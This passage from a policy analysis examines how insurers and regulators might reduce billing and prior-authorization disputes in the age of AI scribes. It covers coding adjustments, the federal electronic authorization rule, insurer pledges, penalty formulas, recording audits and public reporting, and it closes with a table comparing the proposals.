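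In an earlier example, scribes raised a region's share of level 4 visits from 50% to 60%, and the insurer cut all its rates by 3.5%. The insurer could instead cut only the level 4 price, from $130 to about $123. Its spending would return to $110,000 per 1,000 visits, and the price gap between the two levels would shrink from $40 to about $33.

This works without anyone reading a chart, and providers can't undo it by filing more appeals. But it also cuts payment for correct codes. The clinic that never bought a scribe loses about $3,300 per 1,000 visits, and a doctor who correctly bills 70% of her visits at level 4 loses about $4,700.

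Cutting prices only at practices whose coding levels rise sharply would spare both of them. However, a practice could avoid the cut by raising its levels slowly. The policy would also penalize practices that had just stopped undercoding, but not those that had always overcoded.

An insurer could go further and pay $110 for every level 3 or level 4 visit, which would end disputes over which of the two levels applies. The doctor with many complex patients would get $110,000 for work worth $118,000 at the old prices, which would give her a reason to prefer healthier patients. Adjusting the flat price for patients' illnesses would remove that reason, but it would make payment depend on recorded diagnoses again.

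### The precedent in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage pays this way, and its coding adjustment lowers every plan's risk scores by the same percentage.

Suppose two plans of equal size have equally healthy members, whose true average score is 1.0. One plan codes accurately and the other overstates its scores by 12%. A cut of 5.7% brings Medicare's total spending back to the right level:

| | Accurate plan | Overcoding plan |
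|---|---|---|
| Recorded score | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Score after the cut | 0.943 | 1.057 |
| Monthly payment per member, at a $1,000 base | $943 | $1,057 |

Per member per month, the accurate plan loses $57 and the overcoding plan keeps $57 too much. The accurate plan can recover its loss only by coding more.

The cut also barely reduces what a plan earns from each new diagnosis. A diagnosis that adds 0.2 to a member's score brought the plan $2,400 a year before the cut and brings about $2,260 after it. An across-the-board cut can protect Medicare's budget if it is large enough, but it gives plans almost no reason to stop adding diagnoses.

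Dai and colleagues recommend recalibrating the risk models so that payments follow patients' true needs. Medicare could also cut each plan's scores based on how intensively it codes. That would be fairer, but Medicare would need a measure of members' health that doesn't come from the plan's own codes.

### The federal rule on electronic authorization

Other proposals are meant to settle the facts before a dispute starts. The most important is a federal rule, CMS-0057-F. According to CMS (2024), it applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and marketplace plans on the federal exchange. It excludes employer plans and all drugs.

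From January 1, 2027, these insurers must offer an application programming interface (API) that lets a provider's record system exchange data directly with the insurer's. *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?* (Lenert, Lane and Wehbe, 2023) describes the technical standards for such an exchange. The provider's system first checks the patient's coverage. The insurer's system then sends either machine-readable approval rules or a questionnaire. The provider's system collects the answers from the patient's record and submits the request. Under the federal rule, the insurer must approve the request, deny it for a specific reason or ask for more information.

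Some requirements of CMS's prior authorization rule took effect in January 2026. Insurers must give a specific reason for each denial, and all except marketplace plans must decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. In April 2026, CMS proposed extending the rule to drugs by October 2027, with limits of 24 hours for urgent requests and 72 hours for others, according to its *Electronic Prior Authorization*.

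Many insurers will probably miss the January deadline for electronic prior authorization. In a survey covered by TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026), only one in ten insurers was completely ready, and 17% hadn't started. 62% said the work had cost more than they expected.

Providers don't have to use the interface, and fewer than a tenth had fully implemented it. One of Medicare's quality programmes gives clinicians an incentive to use it, but they can satisfy the measure by sending a single request electronically in 2027, even if they fax all the others.

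The interface also has to match the insurer's current policy. Block (2026), in *The policy behind the API must keep pace with coverage rules*, stresses that medical policies, code lists, clinical rules and questionnaires must stay aligned. If an insurer stops requiring an X-ray before a scan but forgets to update the questionnaire, the software will keep requesting one.

Participants in PHTI's workshop wanted to extend the requirements to commercial plans and make insurers publish their medical policies in machine-readable form. Clear rules would prevent many failed requests, but a provider's software could also use them to determine exactly what to write. If an insurer requires six weeks of physiotherapy before a knee operation, software that is badly designed or set up to deceive can put "six weeks" in every letter. Asking for the physiotherapist's records would make that harder.

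### What the insurers promised

In June 2025, insurers agreed with the government on six reforms to prior authorization for plans that insure nearly eight in ten Americans, according to CMS (2025). They promised to support the new interfaces in all their lines of business, which would extend the interfaces to employer coverage. Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers made a similar pledge for their self-funded plans in October 2026, according to LaPointe (2026), *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*.

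The best-known promise is that insurers will answer "at least 80 percent of prior authorization approvals" in real time by 2027 (NAIC, *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative*, 2026). The target covers only electronic requests that arrive with all the necessary clinical documents.

The 80% target counts only approved requests that arrive electronically and complete, so it covers far fewer than 80% of all requests. PHTI reports that only 40% of authorization transactions are automated. If 40 of every 100 requests arrive electronically, all of them complete, and the insurer approves 37, it can meet the target by approving about 30 immediately. An insurer could also improve its score by treating more requests as incomplete.

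Insurers also promised to require authorization less often. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Health Plans Reduce Prior Authorization, Support Continuity of Care* reports an 11% reduction, based on the industry's own survey of participating plans. The American Medical Association replied that doctors still complete 39 requests a week, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). That is still a heavy burden, but checking the insurers' claim would require a comparable earlier figure.

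The plans dropped requirements for services with clear guidelines and consistent patterns of use. They probably approved most of those requests anyway, so disputes may have fallen by much less than 11%. The plans can still add new requirements. They also promised to honour a previous insurer's approval for 90 days when a patient changes plans, which should prevent some repeat requests.

### Approval during the visit

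Some companies want to complete the authorization while the patient is still with the doctor. PHTI describes two such projects, one from UnitedHealth's Optum and another from the insurer Highmark and the scribe company Abridge. The software compares the record of the visit with the insurer's policy, then either approves the request or shows the doctor what is missing.

An advantage of prompting the doctor during the visit is that the patient is present. In the earlier knee example, a prompt would have let the doctor ask how long the patient had kept up her physiotherapy.

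The software's prompts could also influence treatment. A doctor who wants 18 sessions of physiotherapy may settle for the 12 that the insurer will approve at once, and the insurer's statistics will then show only an approval. To detect this, the software would have to log the doctor's original request and every change made after a prompt.

PHTI considers the current projects narrow and not yet ready to expand. Appeals reportedly fell in the Optum pilot, but it involved only one hospital system and one company's drug benefit. A general system would have to work with many insurers' policies, some of which rely on proprietary criteria.

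### Where insurers' rules differ

Faster exchange can't settle a disagreement over what counts as necessary care. Insurers don't even agree on which care to review. *Variation and Standardization in Prior Authorization Requirements*, a 2025 preprint by Aya Zaari Jabri and colleagues, reports that only 3% of codes require authorization at all four large insurers.

The researchers' later study of Aetna, Humana and UnitedHealthcare found more overlap. All three required authorization for 638 of 4,645 procedures, or 14%, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). Comparing three insurers instead of four makes agreement more likely, so the two figures don't show that rules have converged. Becker's *Major insurers share prior authorization requirements for just 14% of services* reports that the researchers used ChatGPT to read the insurers' manuals and checked the resulting lists by hand. AJMC (2026) reports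 that they concluded the rules could be collected in a single resource, but that the variation remained unexplained.

In April 2026, more than 50 insurers announced common standards for submitting prior authorization requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health Insurers Move to Standardize Prior Authorization Process* (2026). The standards cover 66 services, and insurers will adopt them on a rolling basis from January 2027. But Jeanette Thornton of AHIP, the insurers' trade group, says in *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms* (2026) that each plan will still set its own medical policies. Two insurers could therefore receive the same form and reach opposite decisions.

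Lenert and colleagues propose a common standard of judgment. Providers would send every insurer the same set of clinical data and the doctor's note. An AI model would then predict what a panel of experts, including patient representatives, would decide. An independent body would certify the model on test cases, and people would oversee it and hear appeals.

In the contest model, disputes cost less when the evidence has more influence on the result, so a trusted common standard could save a lot. Today's language models are far more capable than those available when Lenert and colleagues wrote. Persuading insurers to give up control of their criteria would be the harder part. Providers could also learn to tailor their notes to the language model, so the certifying body would need to keep testing the model on records whose facts it had checked.

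### Reviewing fewer requests

An insurer can avoid a dispute by not requiring doctors to request approval before treatment. Under "gold carding", it exempts doctors whose past requests it nearly always approved. Lenert and colleagues think this suits doctors who repeatedly order the same expensive treatments, such as chemotherapy. However, an exempt doctor may not notice when the approval criteria change. The exemption also rewards doctors for following the insurer's preferences, which may not be best for the patient.

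A doctor could also earn the exemption with easy requests and order more freely afterward. Occasional random checks would limit that without restoring the full paperwork.

Participants in PHTI's workshop suggested paying providers a lower rate in exchange for skipping review. For example, an insurer that reviews 100 requests for a $1,000 scan and refuses eight would spend $4,500 on reviews, at $45 each, and $92,000 on scans. Paying for all 100 scans at a 5% discount would cost $95,000, saving the insurer $1,500. The provider would avoid its own paperwork and perform eight more scans.

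Both sides can gain from the arrangement, but two extra scans per 100 would eliminate the insurer's saving, and some patients might have scans they don't need. PHTI notes that such a change would require insurers to fundamentally restructure their business models.

### Penalties for wrong denials and unsupported codes

Some penalties already exist. Medicare adjusts the WISeR companies' pay based on how often providers win on appeal, and the Justice Department has pursued insurers over coding. A fixed penalty for each overturned denial would give insurers a more direct reason to be careful.

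The size of the penalty depends on how many wrongful denials patients and providers manage to overturn. If V is the sum at stake and r is the share of wrongful denials overturned, denying wrongly stops being profitable when

penalty > V × (1 − r)/r

If doctors overturn only 10% of an insurer's wrongful $40 cuts, the penalty for each overturned cut has to exceed $360, on top of repaying the $40, to make wrongful cuts unprofitable. If software helps doctors overturn 50%, a penalty just above $40 is enough. Cheap appeals would therefore make effective penalties easier to set.

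The same formula applies to unsupported codes if r is the share that audits catch. When audits catch 2% of false level 4 codes, the penalty has to exceed $1,960. A doctor facing that risk might bill level 3 for borderline visits that qualify for level 4, so reserving large penalties for repeated errors would be fairer.

Penalties can also make individual disputes more expensive. A $360 penalty raises the insurer's stake in the appeal to $400, while the doctor's stays at $40. In the simple contest with equal costs, the doctor's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%, and total spending rises from $20 to about $36. Independent reviewers who read the chart would reduce this problem because additional arguments would matter less.

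Insurers now reverse most Medicare Advantage denials that are appealed, but they might stop doing so if regulators penalized every reversal. If regulators penalized only denials that an outside reviewer overturns, an insurer could deny freely and escape the penalty by reversing any denial that was appealed. Random audits of all denials, like the federal inspectors' audit, would avoid both problems because they don't depend on who appeals.

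### Limits on rounds

In the contest model, limiting each side's effort lets cheaper tools save money. A regulator could limit an insurer to one request for missing information and require that request to list everything the insurer needs. The federal interface lets insurers ask for more information, and CMS's summary of the rule mentions no limit on how often they can ask.

Both sides could work around such a limit. A provider might attach the whole chart to be safe, and an insurer might deny a request instead of asking a question about it. Limiting the length of the file and requiring insurers to give a specific reason for each denial would help.

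A limit on rounds also doesn't limit the number of disputes. Thornton says certain providers backed by private equity are abusing the existing federal arbitration process for some out-of-network bills. She speaks for the insurers on the other side of those cases, but easy access to a final decision could plausibly attract weak claims.

Charging the loser of an appeal a fee would discourage appeals that are unlikely to succeed. If the loser pays $20, a doctor who can appeal a $40 payment cut for $2 needs about a 37% chance of winning for the appeal to be worthwhile, compared with 5% without the fee. The insurer would also pay $20 when it lost, which gives it a reason to make fewer doubtful cuts. Small clinics might still drop good cases because they can't risk the fee, so a regulator might charge them less.

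### Comparing recordings with notes

Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note. They also want health systems to disable automatic acceptance so that doctors actively review diagnoses and billing elements, and they suggest certifying scribes that meet documentation standards.

An audit of visit recordings could show whether a doctor managed a patient's diabetes or only mentioned it. About 400 randomly chosen recordings would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within three percentage points. Clinics that delete audio after 30 days would have to keep a random sample for longer, with patients' permission.

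Doctors could learn to pass the audit by saying things just to have them recorded, such as "we'll continue your diabetes medicine," which takes a few seconds and may not reflect much thought. A recording also can't show whether a low blood count was really anaemia, so hospital diagnoses would still require chart reviews. Hospitals and insurers both have a stake in the result, which is a good reason to have independent coders do the grading.

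### Disclosure and public reporting

PHTI's report suggests requiring providers to disclose when AI generates or supports their coding. Mello and colleagues want insurers to report which AI tools they used, how they used them and the results. They would also require insurers to attest that AI handles only straightforward approvals and that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI summary or recommendation.

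Reporting the AI product and version would be more useful than simply declaring that AI was used, because researchers could then compare coding before and after a change of product or version. Regulators would soon learn very little from a simple declaration, since most notes and claims will probably involve AI. Insurers might also use the declarations to choose whose visits to downcode, which would give doctors a reason to hide their tools.

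The federal rule has already produced some public figures. In KFF's analysis of 14 insurers with about 71 million members, denial rates for standard requests in 2025 ranged from 12% to 18% across types of coverage, according to Advisory Board (2026). Among six Medicare Advantage insurers, they ranged from 5% to 17%. These overall rates don't show whether an insurer refused more MRI scans or more nursing-home stays, or whether software was involved. Advisory Board also reports a call for standardized data on types of service, reasons for denial and results of appeals.

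A better report would also list, for each tool, how many cases it handled, how many ended in denial, how often reviewers overruled it and how long they had each file open. This would have revealed Cigna's 1.2-second reviews without a leak. The report would have to cover every automated tool, because Cigna says PxDx, the tool used in those reviews, isn't AI.

Reviewers could leave files open while they did something else, so regulators would still need to read a sample of cases. Dai and colleagues also want insurers to publish their criteria for downcoding. That would help doctors contest mistakes, though some would use them to bill just below the threshold for review.

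### How the proposals compare

The answers in the table are judgments from the evidence and reasoning above, because no study has tested the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Does it cut the number of disputes? | Does it protect correct claims? | Does it keep a person answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices for higher codes | Probably, because less money is at stake | No, correct codes also lose value | No effect |
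| Across-the-board coding adjustment | No, plans still gain by coding more | No, accurate coders lose most | No effect |
| Electronic requests and published rules | Yes for missing paperwork, little for clinical disagreements | Mostly, if the record is complete | No effect |
| Approval during the visit | Yes for simple requests | Mostly, but it may steer doctors to cheaper care | Partly, since the doctor can correct the facts |
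| Fewer authorization requirements | Yes, if the dropped rules caused disputes | Yes | Yes, the treating doctor decides |
| Penalties for errors | Uncertain, since each appeal matters more | Yes, if independent reviewers judge the chart | Only if the penalty reaches the people responsible |
| Limits on rounds and loser-pays fees | Yes | Less well for small clinics | No effect |
| Audits of recordings | Indirectly, by discouraging false codes | Yes | Yes, the doctor who signed the note |
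| Public reports by tool | Not directly | Indirectly, by revealing suspicious patterns | Yes, if they include review times and overrules |
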